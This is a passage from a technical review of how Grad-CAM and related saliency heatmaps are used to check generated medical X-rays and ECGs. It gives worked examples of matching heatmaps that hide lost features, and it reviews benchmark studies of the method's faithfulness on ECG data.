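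Even with a good reference, a difference of 0.03 would be hard to interpret, because the main text does not give a margin of error for the overlap scores or the number of X-rays behind them. Researchers also have to choose how warm a pixel must be to count as part of a heatmap's region, and a different cut-off could change the result by more than 0.03.

The heatmaps may also have improved for a reason that has little to do with how well the generator preserved signs of disease. Rehman and colleagues suggest that having an equal number of generated X-rays for each disease label helped their classifiers. A balanced set of real X-rays might have improved the heatmaps just as much. Rehman and colleagues did balance their CheXpert subset, but the classifiers trained on real data also used two other collections.

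### Attention maps for 2,898 dental X-rays

*PanoDiff-SR* (Jain, Neves de Freitas and colleagues, 2025), which generated panoramic X-rays of the teeth and jaws, reports the most thorough measurements. The study trained a vision transformer to tell real X-rays from generated ones, and did not use Grad-CAM or a diagnostic classifier. A vision transformer is a network that divides an image into patches and uses attention layers to combine information from them. It was right 97.5% of the time, compared with 68.5% for six dentists who saw each image for about 12 seconds.

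Jain and colleagues first looked at attention maps for 30 randomly chosen X-rays. The network's attention seemed consistently focused on the teeth and jaw in real images, and more spread out in generated ones. Some generated images had maps like those of real ones, which they took as a sign that these images were especially realistic.

They then checked these impressions on all 2,898 X-rays kept out of training, half of them real. They used attention rollout, which combines the weights from successive attention layers to estimate how much each patch contributes. For every X-ray, they calculated how evenly the attention was spread and what share of it fell on the teeth and jaw.

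Attention was more spread out on the generated X-rays. In a random pair of one generated and one real X-ray, the generated one would have the more spread-out map 80% of the time. The difference was consistent but not large. On average, the spread was equivalent to dividing attention evenly among about 446 patches on generated X-rays, compared with 422 on real ones.

But the impression that the network focused more on anatomy in real images was wrong. If anything, it focused on anatomy slightly more in the generated X-rays, where the teeth received 11.9% of the attention and the jaw 40.3%, compared with 11.5% and 39.6% in the real ones. The system's developers had drawn one correct conclusion and one mistaken one from thirty randomly chosen maps, and most of the other studies relied on far fewer maps.

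Jain and colleagues used a single average outline of the teeth and jaw for all the X-rays, so the measured shares are approximate for any one patient. They caution that attention weights show where a network draws information from, which may differ from what determines its answer.

More importantly, the network was trained to detect forgeries. It may have attended to the teeth in generated images because their texture was wrong, so an equal share of attention does not mean the teeth were equally realistic. It also does not show whether signs of decay or a cyst would survive generation. The generator could not be set to produce a particular disease, so its images had no intended diagnosis to check.

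In another experiment, they ran MedSAM, a general program for outlining objects in medical images, on real and generated X-rays and compared its outlines and confidence scores. They then made the same comparison between real X-rays from different datasets. On a scale from 0 (no difference) to 1 (complete separation), the real datasets differed from each other by up to 0.32, while real and generated X-rays differed by at most 0.11. Without the comparison among real images, nobody could tell whether 0.11 was a lot. A heatmap study could likewise measure how much the maps of two real patients with the same disease differ.

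### How researchers chose the examples

Six of these eight studies judged the maps only by eye, while Rehman and colleagues and Jain and colleagues scored them. The eight are not a systematic sample of the field, so that proportion is only a rough guide. *Quality Assessment and Model Training Impact of Synthetic Images* (2026), a systematic review of diagnostic imaging, recorded whether experts had reviewed the results in each study that used heatmaps or similar methods, and whether anyone had checked those results against reference annotations. It treated this evidence separately from classification scores because synthetic images can improve performance "while also altering the visual features used by a model".

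A few examples can mislead even when researchers choose them at random. If a generator's heatmaps failed to match the real ones three-quarters of the time, two random pairs would still both match about 1 time in 16. For 30 random pairs to all match with the same probability, the failure rate would have to be about 9%. These calculations do not apply if the researchers pick the pairs by hand.

Some studies reduced this problem by using a rule to select their examples. *Image Turing test* used X-rays that all six radiologists had rejected, rather than choosing them for their heatmaps. McKnight and colleagues chose their networks at random. Jain and colleagues chose their first 30 X-rays at random, then measured the whole test set. Pandey and colleagues do not explain how they chose their two pairs, and Hernandez-Cruz and colleagues describe their three images only as a sample.

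### Which heatmaps would have counted against the generator

The table lists the results that researchers took as favourable in six of the studies.

| Study | Maps read by eye | Result taken as favourable |
|---|---|---|
| Pandey and colleagues | 2 pairs | The same finding, but in the opposite lung |
| *Image Turing test and its applications on synthetic chest radiographs* | 3 generated X-rays | Lesions marked in images that all the radiologists had rejected |
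| Hernandez-Cruz and colleagues | 3 generated X-rays | Red areas similar to those in a COVID-19 case |
| McKnight and colleagues | 1 network per dataset | The defect highlighted by networks of very different accuracy |
| Slootweg and colleagues | 4 images per scan type | Different regions, some of them linked to Alzheimer's disease |
| Rehman and colleagues | Selected cases, plus overlap scores | Different regions from the classifier trained on real X-rays |

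Researchers counted similar heatmaps in the generator's favour in some studies and different heatmaps in others. Either interpretation can make sense on its own. For instance, if a classifier trained on real X-rays relies on pacemakers, a different heatmap may well be an improvement. But researchers then need separate evidence of where the disease is, because without it they can interpret any difference as progress.

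These papers do report negative findings, but usually in the details. Slootweg and colleagues describe the artefact and the lack of clinically related features in their appendix, while their abstract mentions only relevant regions. The polyp study reports a decline with too many generated images. None of the eight papers concludes from its heatmaps alone that a generator had lost a diagnostic feature. Most of the teams were presenting their own generator or their own way of using one, so they had little incentive to look for such a result.

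These studies could have defined a failure in advance. Pandey and colleagues could have counted a finding in the wrong lung as a failure, which is what they saw. Hernandez-Cruz and colleagues could have done the same for a heatmap that didn't change when a healthy X-ray became a COVID-19 one. Rehman and colleagues could have asked radiologists to outline the disease before anyone saw the heatmaps, and accepted a lower overlap as evidence against their generator. Some of McKnight and colleagues' networks missed most of the defects, so they could have checked whether the heatmaps from these networks looked worse than those from the good ones. The heatmaps they printed did not look worse, which suggests that their comparison could not have detected a poor generator.

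## What Grad-CAM computes and what two matching heatmaps imply

Heatmaps can look right even when a generator or classifier is poor, partly because several steps in the Grad-CAM calculation discard information about the signal. Working through small networks by hand shows what is lost, and therefore which faults matching heatmaps can hide.

### From activations to colours

Suppose that the late convolutional layer has several templates, or channels, and divides the ECG into *Z* positions. The activation *A*ₖ(*i*) is the strength of channel *k*'s match at position *i*, and *y* is the class score. Grad-CAM then takes four steps:

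1. For every activation, compute the gradient ∂*y*/∂*A*ₖ(*i*). This is the rate at which the score would change if that one activation rose slightly.
2. Average the gradients over all positions to get one weight per channel: αₖ = (1/*Z*) Σᵢ ∂*y*/∂*A*ₖ(*i*).
3. At each position, add up the weighted channels and replace a negative total with zero: *L*(*i*) = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ*A*ₖ(*i*)). ReLU, the rectified linear unit, is the function that makes this replacement.
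4. Stretch the *Z* values to the length of the ECG and divide them by the largest, so that the warmest point is always 1.

Selvaraju and colleagues describe the weights as a partial linearization of the rest of the network. In other words, Grad-CAM treats each channel as if it had the same effect on the score wherever in the signal it is active.

For one common design, this is exactly true. Many networks average each channel over all positions and then combine the averages in a single linear layer, with an output weight *w*ₖ for each channel and a constant *b*, called the bias:

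*y* = *b* + Σₖ *w*ₖ · (1/*Z*) Σᵢ *A*ₖ(*i*)

Every gradient in channel *k* is then *w*ₖ/*Z*, so averaging them changes nothing. Before the ReLU, the map's value at position *i* is (1/*Z*) Σₖ *w*ₖ*A*ₖ(*i*). These values add up to *y* − *b*, and each one is that position's contribution to the score. The ReLU then removes the negative contributions, and dividing by the largest value makes the total impossible to recover from the heatmap.

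### Identical heatmaps, opposite predictions

For example, a network of this kind might have two channels and four positions, with output weights of 1 and 0.5 and a bias of −0.5. It predicts the disease when the score is above zero. A real ECG produces activations of (0, 2, 0, 0) in the first channel and (0, 0, 1, 0) in the second. The channel averages are 0.5 and 0.25, so the score is 1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25 − 0.5 = 0.125, and the network predicts the disease.

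A generated ECG matches the same templates in the same places, but only half as strongly. Its score is 0.25 + 0.0625 − 0.5 = −0.1875, so the network predicts no disease.

Grad-CAM's channel weights are 0.25 and 0.125 for both signals. The contributions are (0, 0.5, 0.125, 0) for the real ECG and (0, 0.25, 0.0625, 0) for the generated one. Dividing each by its largest value gives (0, 1, 0.25, 0) for both, so the two heatmaps are identical, although the generated ECG has lost half the evidence and the classifier no longer detects the disease.

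The same would happen if the generated ECG kept a tenth of the evidence. A generator that smooths its output could cause this kind of loss, for example by raising the ST segment only half as much as in the real recording. In a real network the activations would not all shrink by the same factor, so the maps would match only approximately.

Researchers can easily fix this fault by printing the score next to each heatmap and using one colour scale for both. To do this, they divide each map by the largest value in the real ECG's map. The generated map would then be (0, 0.5, 0.125, 0), and the loss would be visible.

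Selvaraju and colleagues produced a more extreme case with a photograph of a dog and a cat. They made imperceptible changes to the picture until the network assigned "airliner" a probability above 99.99%. The probability of "boxer", the dog's breed, fell from 0.40 to about 10⁻²⁰, but the heatmaps for the two animals still marked them correctly. They presented this robustness as a strength of Grad-CAM. For someone checking a generator it is a weakness, because the heatmap doesn't show that the prediction has collapsed. However, they designed the changes to fool the network, and an ordinary generator is unlikely to have such a drastic effect.

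The heatmaps survived partly because Grad-CAM normally uses the class score before the softmax, which converts the scores of competing classes into probabilities. The airliner's score can overtake the dog's while the evidence for the dog stays in place. Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, showed that if researchers use the probability instead, the map for two classes before the ReLU becomes *p*(1 − *p*)(*E*₁ − *E*₂), where *p* is the probability of the first class and *E*₁ and *E*₂ are the two classes' ordinary maps. Subtracting the second map removes regions that count equally towards both classes. But the factor *p*(1 − *p*) approaches zero as the network becomes certain. In Cai's example, a network identified an axolotl, a kind of salamander, with a probability above 1 − 10⁻¹⁵, and the probability-based map failed to highlight the animal. Because the two versions can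 differ for the same signal, a comparison of real and generated data has to use the same one throughout.

### When the gradients cancel

Averaging the gradients can also hide positions that affect the score when a network's final layer treats positions differently. For example, if a single channel has activations of 3 and 1 at its two positions and the score is *y* = *A*(1) − *A*(2) = 2, the gradients are 1 and −1. Their average is zero, so the channel's weight is zero and the heatmap is blank, even though a change at either position would change the score.

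Doctors use a subtraction like this to identify a raised ST segment, measuring its height relative to the baseline. A classifier that receives single heartbeats, all aligned at the R wave, could learn to subtract the baseline from the ST segment, and Grad-CAM would then highlight neither. A generated heartbeat with activations of (1, 3) would score −2 instead of the real heartbeat's 2, but its heatmap would also be blank.

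Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, proposed a repair. Their method, HiResCAM, multiplies each activation by its own gradient before adding up the channels:

*H*(*i*) = ReLU(Σₖ ∂*y*/∂*A*ₖ(*i*) · *A*ₖ(*i*))

In the subtraction example, the values before the ReLU are (3, −1). They add up to the score of 2, and the heatmap highlights the first position. Draelos and Carin proved that this works for any network with a single linear layer after its last convolutional layer, because HiResCAM's values are then the terms that the linear layer adds up.

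If the network averages each channel first, all the gradients within a channel are equal, and HiResCAM and Grad-CAM produce the same heatmap. Draelos and Carin list the widely used ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets as networks of this kind. On these networks, HiResCAM therefore doesn't fix the problem with the half-strength ECG. For networks with several layers after the convolutions, neither method comes with a guarantee. What we can learn from a published ECG heatmap depends on the layers that follow the classifier's convolutions, so papers that print heatmaps should describe those layers.

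Cai connected both methods to the Shapley value, a game-theory rule for dividing a team's earnings according to what each member adds, averaged over every order in which the members could join. He treated the positions as the team and the score as the earnings. If the rest of the network is approximately linear around the current signal, HiResCAM gives each position its Shapley value. Grad-CAM does so only in the layer just before average pooling. His tests on 50,000 photographs suggest that Grad-CAM's weights are informative in that layer. When he kept only the highlighted parts, the ResNet-50 network's confidence fell by 14% on average, compared with 67% for maps with random channel weights.

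People who judge heatmaps by eye can prefer the less faithful ones. Draelos and Carin asked 42 crowd workers to compare Grad-CAM and HiResCAM heatmaps for 250 combinations of a photograph and an object, using a network for which only HiResCAM is guaranteed to be faithful. For 18 of the 20 kinds of object, the workers more often judged Grad-CAM's heatmap to be better focused on the object. The gap was largest for sofas, at 80% to 13%. Draelos and Carin explain that Grad-CAM's averaging of the gradients tends to spread the highlighting over more of the object than the network used.

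The error can also make Grad-CAM highlight the wrong organ. In chest CT scans, Draelos and Carin found examples in which Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and the body wall for a finding in the lungs, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs for the same scan and network. *Explainable multiple abnormality classification of chest CT volumes* (2021), which introduced that network, also warns that Grad-CAM can highlight irrelevant locations.

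Blank maps also occur in practice. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) shows an almost uniformly dark Grad-CAM heatmap for a wafer with a defect in its centre. Cancelling gradients may not be the cause, because a map goes dark whenever no position has a positive total. Whatever the cause, two blank maps would match perfectly, so a study that scores heatmap agreement has to exclude or report them.

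### Heat where the network cannot look

Grad-CAM applies each channel's weight to the whole channel, including positions that the later layers ignore. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) tested how much this matters by building networks that could not use part of the image.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues began with a small, untrained network whose single linear layer ignored the lower half of the image. They proved that, with more than 20 channels, the average Grad-CAM value over many random sets of weights is above zero wherever the image is not black, even in the ignored half. This result is weaker than it may sound, because the average is above zero only because the ReLU removes negative values. Before the ReLU, the weighted total across channels at each position is as likely to be negative as positive. They acknowledge that the theorem covers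 only untrained networks with one linear layer.

They therefore trained a realistic network on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They used a version of VGG16, which has three fully connected layers after its convolutions, and permanently set some of the connections to zero so that the bottom 24% of each photograph could not affect the output. This reduced accuracy only slightly. The correct label was among the network's top five predictions for 87.0% of the photographs, compared with 90.4% without the restriction.

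The test used two sets of 100 pictures, each with one animal in the visible part and another of the same species in the part that the network could not use. The score was the heatmap's strength in the unusable part divided by its strength over the whole picture, with strength measured as the square root of the sum of squared values. Grad-CAM averaged 22.7% on one set and 21.6% on the other. A uniform heatmap would score about 49%, so Grad-CAM's heat was concentrated in the visible part, but a substantial amount still fell where there should have been none. HiResCAM scored zero, and the other six methods ranged from 18.5% to 55.8%.

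A classifier with the same kind of final layers could produce matching heatmaps over a stretch of ECG that it ignores. Suppose one channel detects sharp spikes and has a positive weight because of the beats the classifier uses. The heatmap will also highlight the beats the classifier ignores, in both real and generated traces. This cannot happen at the last convolutional layer of a network that averages each channel and then applies one linear layer, because every position counts equally.

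### Forty cells for ten seconds

Late convolutional layers have far fewer positions than the signal has samples. PPGFlowECG, for example, generates ten-second ECGs of 1,280 samples. Suppose, for illustration, that a classifier halves this length five times before its last convolutional layer. The heatmap would then have 40 cells of 0.25 seconds each.

A normal QRS complex lasts about 0.08 seconds, or about a third of a cell. At 75 beats per minute, a whole heartbeat spans just over three cells. Depending on where the boundaries fall, the cell containing the QRS complex may also contain the P wave before it or part of the ST segment after it, and the heatmap cannot separate them.

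Stretching the map to 1,280 values makes it look smoother without making it more precise. With the usual interpolation, the software calculates about 31 of every 32 values from their neighbours. The colour may peak over an R wave just because the centre of the cell happens to be there. A heatmap this coarse also could not reveal the timing errors that Wang and colleagues measured in PPGFlowECG's output. The average error of 48 milliseconds in the width of the QRS complex is about a fifth of a cell, and the error of 69 milliseconds in the PR interval is little more than a quarter.

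The network can also use signal from outside the highlighted cells. Each position in a late layer responds to a stretch of signal wider than its own cell, because every convolution draws on neighbouring positions. In the restricted network of Taimeskhanov and colleagues, only the bottom 24% of the picture had no effect on the output, but HiResCAM was always blank over the bottom 61%. The strip in between, more than a third of the picture, could change the prediction, but only through cells higher up. So even HiResCAM, which never highlighted the unusable part, left out regions that the network used.

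An earlier layer would have more and smaller cells, but Selvaraju and colleagues found that Grad-CAM becomes worse at telling classes apart in earlier layers, and the mathematical guarantees apply only to the last layer. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) recommends choosing the layer carefully and warns that Grad-CAM may highlight the background or imaging artefacts. Researchers could also make two heatmaps look more alike by changing the layer, so they should choose it before they see the results.

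### The same place with a different waveform

Even a finer heatmap would not show what the signal looks like at the highlighted place. The network distinguishes waveforms by which channels respond to them, but Grad-CAM adds the channels together, so the map does not show which ones responded.

Suppose the first channel of the two-channel network responds to a raised ST segment and the second to a noise pattern that happened to accompany heart attacks in the training data. In the real ECG, the ST segment at position 2 is raised. In a generated ECG, it is normal, but noise at the same position produces an activation of 4 in the second channel. The contribution is 0.5 in both cases, so the heatmaps and the scores are identical. Using the same colour scale for both maps would not reveal the difference.

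The ReLU can also hide a difference. The model could have a third channel that responds to P waves, with an output weight of −1 because a P wave is evidence against atrial fibrillation. A real ECG with atrial fibrillation has no P waves, so this channel stays at zero. If a generated ECG has a P wave at position 1, with an activation of 2, the score drops by 0.5 and the prediction reverses. The total at position 1 is negative, so the ReLU replaces it with zero, and the heatmap looks the same as it would without the P wave.

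The table compares these cases with the real ECG. It also includes a generated ECG that is identical to the real one except for an artefact at position 4, where the first channel has an activation of 8.

| Signal | Contributions at the four positions | Score | Scaled heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ECG | 0, 0.5, 0.125, 0 | 0.125 | 0, 1, 0.25, 0 |
| Half-strength features | 0, 0.25, 0.0625, 0 | −0.1875 | 0, 1, 0.25, 0 |
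| Noise in place of a raised ST segment | 0, 0.5, 0.125, 0 | 0.125 | 0, 1, 0.25, 0 |
| Added P wave | −0.5, 0.5, 0.125, 0 | −0.375 | 0, 1, 0.25, 0 |
| Added artefact | 0, 0.5, 0.125, 2 | 2.125 | 0, 0.25, 0.06, 1 |

The three signals with lost or altered features have the same heatmap as the real ECG, while the only signal that kept every feature has a different heatmap.

Selvaraju and colleagues justified the ReLU by arguing that negative regions probably belong to other classes. That makes sense for a photograph of a cat and a dog, but in an ECG the negative evidence may be part of the diagnosis. Cai suggests the map before the ReLU may be the better explanation, because some regions count against the prediction. Printing that map, with a separate colour for negative values, would show the added P wave.

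A heatmap can highlight the place where a feature would normally be even when the feature is absent. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, describes a classifier that had learned to rely on a marker that the author always added in the same spot. The Grad-CAM heatmap peaked at that spot in all the test images with the marker and in 92% of those without it. A simpler method, which uses the gradient of each pixel, peaked there in only 56% of the unmarked images. The textbook treats this as an advantage of Grad-CAM because it reveals the classifier's reliance on the spot even when the marker is missing. But if a generator had erased the marker, the heatmaps from before and after would usually still have matched.

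### Do the impossibility theorems apply to Grad-CAM?

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that some widely used saliency methods can be no better than guessing at the basic task of predicting, from a feature's importance, how the model's output would respond if that feature changed.

Their theorems cover methods with two properties. A method is complete if the importance values of all features add up to the difference between the model's output for an input and its average output for a set of reference inputs, called the baseline. A method is linear if, whenever the model adds up separate functions of each feature, a feature's importance depends only on that feature's function. Two popular methods, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, have both properties.

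Two models with one feature each show the difficulty. In both, the feature's value is 1 and its baseline is 0. The first model's output equals the feature. The second's rises from 0 to 1 as the feature goes from 0 to 0.5, then stays at 1. Completeness requires an importance of 1 in both cases, because each output is 1 higher than at the baseline. But lowering the feature to 0.9 changes only the first model's output.

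Bilodeau and colleagues generalised this by constructing a model for any pairing of an importance value with a model behaviour near the input. A user therefore cannot infer the behaviour from the value alone. Any rule that turns importance values into a yes-or-no answer has a guaranteed sensitivity and specificity that add up to at most 1, which is no better than a coin toss.

The proof rests on two assumptions. First, the feature must be able to vary around its current value, and part of the baseline must lie outside the range in question. Second, the set of possible models must be flexible enough to combine any behaviour near the input with straight-line pieces elsewhere, as neural networks usually are. The result concerns the worst case among these models, so a method could still do well on the networks people actually train.

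The theorems do not cover Grad-CAM, because it is generally neither complete nor linear. In the subtraction example, its values add up to zero, but the score differs by 2 from the score for zero activations, so it is not complete. It is not linear because the first position would have an importance of 3 on its own but has zero when the second is present. If the network averages each channel and applies one linear layer, the map before the ReLU is complete and linear with respect to the activations. But that last part of the network is then too simple to meet the second assumption, and the contributions do show how the score depends on the activations.

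The fact that the theorems do not cover Grad-CAM is a weak defence of it. They do not apply partly because Grad-CAM's values, in general, do not add up to anything meaningful, and the worked examples show that the method has its own ambiguities. Bilodeau and colleagues also tested five other methods on networks trained to classify small images, and all five performed about as well as guessing. However, they tested single pixels, which is harder than testing a whole region.

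Their alternative is to change the feature and run the model again. They calculate that, under certain conditions, about 20,000 runs would be enough to find out reliably whether a model is sensitive to any of ten pixels. More specific questions need far fewer runs. For example, testing whether lowering the ST segment by 0.1 millivolts changes the prediction takes one extra run per ECG.

Later theoretical work raises more problems, though it doesn't address Grad-CAM directly. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that importance values for single features fail even for very simple models if one group of features is correlated, and recommends scoring groups of features instead. Group scores would suit atrial fibrillation, because no single position in the signal contains an irregular rhythm. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows that methods built on the usual axioms, such as completeness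 and linearity, tend to produce similar results. So if SHAP and Integrated Gradients agree about a generated ECG, the second method adds less independent support than it seems to.

### What follows from a match or a mismatch

Suppose the same classifier processes both signals and averages each channel before a single linear layer. If the scaled heatmaps from its last convolutional layer are identical, the positive contributions to the diagnosis score are distributed across the cells in the same proportions. The generator has therefore not added an artefact that dominates the score or moved the main evidence elsewhere, as it did in one of Pandey and colleagues' X-rays, where a nodule appeared in the opposite lung. It may still have weakened the features, replaced them with something else in the same cell, or added evidence against the diagnosis. If the classifier has more complicated layers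 after the last convolutional layer, the proportions may differ even when the heatmaps match.

If the heatmaps differ, the signals differ too, but the difference may not matter medically. A beat that arrives a quarter of a second late would move the heat to the next cell. An artefact can also make accurately reproduced features look faint. In the table, the value at position 2 falls from 1 to 0.25 although nothing there has changed. Some difference is inevitable for signals generated from a label.

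Matching heatmaps are weaker evidence that a generator is good the more often bad generators also produce them. Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of good generators and 60% of bad ones have matching heatmaps. Someone who gave a generator a 50% chance of being good should raise that to 60% after a match and lower it to 20% after a mismatch. No published comparison includes an estimate of the rate for bad generators. Researchers could estimate it by damaging real ECGs, for example by flattening the ST segment, and counting how often the heatmaps still match.

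*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes saliency methods as measuring the sensitivity of one model's output at one input. Whether a generator preserves diagnostic features is a broader question because it concerns many signals and their medical meaning.

Two classifiers can be compared on the same real ECG, so matching heatmaps highlight the same part of the same waveform. Both networks may be using the same feature, but one could be responding to the height of the QRS complex and the other to its width.

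A mismatch between two classifiers' heatmaps is harder to interpret. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved a limit on ranking features that tend to occur together, as missing P waves and an irregular rhythm do in atrial fibrillation. Two equally accurate networks may rely mainly on different features from such a group. A ranking that is the same for both networks must then be wrong for at least one of them, unless it ranks the features as tied. If the features are interchangeable, retraining reverses their order half the time. They checked the proof by computer and found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets.

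Their theorem concerns the overall importance of features, so it does not directly predict how individual Grad-CAM heatmaps will differ. But the same mechanism could make heatmaps differ even if the generated data were perfect. Researchers can measure this variation by training several classifiers on the same real data with different random starting values and comparing their heatmaps. A classifier trained on generated data should count as different only if its heatmaps differ from those of the real-data classifiers by more than the real-data classifiers' heatmaps differ from one another. Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging importance values over at least 25 retrained models, which reduced reversals to below 1%. They used gradient-boosted decision trees, so these figures may not carry over to neural networks.

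## Tests of Grad-CAM where the right answer is known

Grad-CAM's formula shows which errors are possible, but not how common they are in medical data. That is hard to measure because researchers rarely know which parts of a signal a classifier used. Several teams have therefore given a network a task in which only one part of the signal should matter, or deleted the highlighted parts to see whether the prediction changes. Two such studies on ECGs reached opposite conclusions about Grad-CAM.

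### Heatmaps from networks with random weights

An older test is easier to pass. If a heatmap explains what a network has learned, it should change when researchers erase that learning. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues replaced the trained weights of image classifiers with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards, and compared the heatmaps before and after. They also trained networks on shuffled labels, which leave nothing real to learn. *Confounder-Matched Deep Learning on Cardiac CT* (Karimov, Zaim Gökbay and Baş, 2026) reports that Grad-CAM's heatmaps changed in both tests. The methods that failed were Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which McKnight and colleagues used for their aircraft panels.

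Medical researchers have since repeated the test on their own classifiers. In *X-Beat*, Tahsin, Adarbah and Noore (2026) trained a network to sort pictures of ECGs into four classes, and it classified 92% of 186 test images correctly. They compared its heatmaps with those from an untrained network of the same design, but didn't report how many images they used for the comparison. The mean correlation between the heatmaps was close to zero (−0.038). The warmest 20% of each map had an intersection over union of 0.139, little more than the 0.11 or so expected for two regions of that size placed at random.

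Ouerhani, Hadidi and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Childhood Pneumonia Diagnosis Based on Multi-Model Feature Fusion*, tested three networks that detect pneumonia in children's chest X-rays. For each network, they ran the randomisation test on only four of the 5,856 X-rays in their dataset because the test takes a lot of computing. They measured structural similarity, which compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two pictures and equals 1 if they are identical. It ranged from 0.09 to 0.48 for VGG-19 and from 0.05 to 0.43 for MobileNet-V2. For ResNet-50, it fell from about 0.5 to below 0.15 as they randomised more layers.

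They concluded that Grad-CAM reliably reflects what the networks learned, but they tested only four X-rays per network, which is a small sample for that conclusion. It is also unclear whether a similarity of 0.48 is low, because they give no score for two unrelated heatmaps, and two smooth blobs on a dark background could be fairly similar by chance.

The VGG-19 result has another weakness. Ouerhani and colleagues used convolutional layers already trained on everyday photographs and trained only the final layers on X-rays. Randomising the convolutional layers therefore erased visual features learned from photographs, not anything learned about pneumonia. The test showed that the heatmaps depended on those features, but not whether they depended on signs of disease.

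Karimov and colleagues measured how similar unrelated heatmaps are. They trained networks to recognise tetralogy of Fallot, a congenital heart defect, on CT scans of 84 children. The rank correlation between the old and new heatmaps dropped to −0.024 as soon as they randomised the last convolutional block, compared with 0.010 for pairs of random maps. When they retrained the networks on shuffled labels, the correlation was 0.208. These heatmaps therefore depended on training.

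Passing the test is still weak evidence, because Grad-CAM almost always passes when the output weights are random. In the two-channel network from earlier, the output weights of 1 and 0.5 put the warmest point at position 2. If we replace them with random weights of −0.3 and 0.8, the contribution at position 2 becomes negative and the only heat is at position 3. The heatmap has changed, so Grad-CAM passes. But the generated ECG with half-strength features has the same heatmap as the real one both before and after the change, so the test doesn't reveal that Grad-CAM misses the weakened features.

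Testing whether heatmaps change with the network's weights would also have missed the heat that Taimeskhanov and colleagues found in parts of photographs that their network could not use, because that heat depends on the trained weights and would change with them. Karimov and colleagues call sensitivity to the weights "a necessary condition, not evidence of faithfulness".

### Finding the abnormal beat

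*Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods for Electrocardiogram* (Suh, Kim and colleagues, 2022) used recordings in which every heartbeat is labeled. The network classified about eight seconds of single-lead ECG (2,049 samples) as having only normal beats, some early beats that started in the atria, or some early beats that started in the ventricles. Since the other beats in the recording were normal, a good heatmap should highlight the early ones.

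They compared eleven saliency methods using three scores:

- **Overlap.** If the abnormal beats contain *n* samples, take the *n* warmest samples of the heatmap, *A*, and the *n* samples of the abnormal beats, *B*. The score is |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|, the intersection over union.
- **Pointing game.** This is the share of recordings in which the single warmest sample lies in an abnormal beat.
- **Degradation.** Flatten the signal in windows of 16 samples (64 milliseconds), warmest first, and record how the probability of the correct class falls. Then repeat the process with the coolest windows first. The score is the area between the two curves, after scaling the probability to run from 1 for the intact signal to 0 for the fully flattened one.

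Suh and colleagues trained the network five times on different splits of the data. They scored the saliency methods only on recordings with early beats that the network classified correctly with a probability above 90%, about 3,272 per run. This kept the classifier's mistakes from counting against the methods.

| Method | Overlap | Pointing game | Degradation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.485 | 0.705 | 0.888 |
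| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.315 | 0.571 | 0.694 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.224 | 0.684 | 0.885 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.219 | 0.590 | 0.879 |
| Input × Gradient | 0.218 | 0.574 | 0.875 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.213 | 0.556 | 0.883 |
| Saliency (plain gradient) | 0.190 | 0.365 | 0.346 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.190 | 0.365 | 0.346 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.138 | 0.225 | 0.384 |
| LIME | 0.121 | 0.340 | 0.423 |
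| KernelSHAP | 0.116 | 0.398 | 0.237 |
| Random values | 0.109 | 0.186 | 0.004 |

Grad-CAM ranked first on all three, and Suh and colleagues concluded that it is the most appropriate method for ECGs. Its overlap of 0.485 means that roughly 65% of its warmest samples were in the abnormal beats, compared with about 37% for Integrated Gradients and 20% for random values.

However, Grad-CAM has a clear lead only on the overlap score. Four other methods are within 0.013 of it on degradation, the only one of the three scores that measures what the network used.

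Blurry heatmaps also tend to get higher overlap scores. Suh and colleagues counted each beat as running from the midpoint of the gap before it to the midpoint of the gap after it, which includes flat stretches of signal. Suppose that one abnormal beat lasts 200 samples and the network recognises it by its wide QRS complex, which takes up 30 of them. A heatmap that highlights only those 30 samples, with the rest of its values random, would score about 0.12. A heatmap that covers the whole beat evenly would score 1, although it reveals less about what the network used.

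The pointing game does not have this bias, and Grad-CAM's score on it is good but not excellent. In about 30% of the recordings, the heatmap's warmest point was in a normal beat, even though the network was confident and correct. Some of these cases may not be errors, because a beat that starts early in the atria can look almost normal, and the network may recognise it by its timing relative to neighbouring beats.

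In the table, Suh and colleagues' scores for plain gradient saliency match those for Guided Backpropagation to four decimal places on all three measures. Plain gradient saliency colours each sample by how much a small change to it would alter the output. The two methods normally give different maps, so the software may have run the same calculation twice. If it ran Guided Backpropagation both times, the scores for plain saliency are wrong.

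### Finding the right wave within a beat

Many diagnoses depend on one part of a beat rather than on the whole beat. In *Explaining Deep Learning for ECG Analysis*, Wagner, Mehari and colleagues (2024) tested whether heatmaps can locate such a part. They trained networks on PTB-XL, a public collection of 21,799 twelve-lead ECGs, to predict the height of a single type of wave in each lead. A network that predicts the height of the P wave in lead V1 should rely on the P wave in V1, so its heatmap should be warm there.

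Six experiments covered every combination of three waves (P, R and T) and two networks, a small one and a larger XResNet. Each experiment compared Grad-CAM, plain gradient saliency, Integrated Gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation.

To check the lead, they calculated the share of the heatmap's strength that fell on the right one. If *a*ᵢ is the part of the heatmap for lead *i*, and *l* is the lead whose wave the network is predicting, the share is

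*s* = ‖*a*ₗ‖ / Σᵢ ‖*a*ᵢ‖

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of squares over time. A value of 1 means that all the heat is in the right lead, and 1/12 means that it is spread evenly over the twelve.

To check the timing, they cut each heatmap into beats, from 300 milliseconds before the R peak to 500 milliseconds after it. At each moment they combined the twelve leads by taking the square root of the sum of squares, then averaged over beats and target leads to get a single curve over the heartbeat. A method passed if the curve peaked around the wave whose height the network was predicting.

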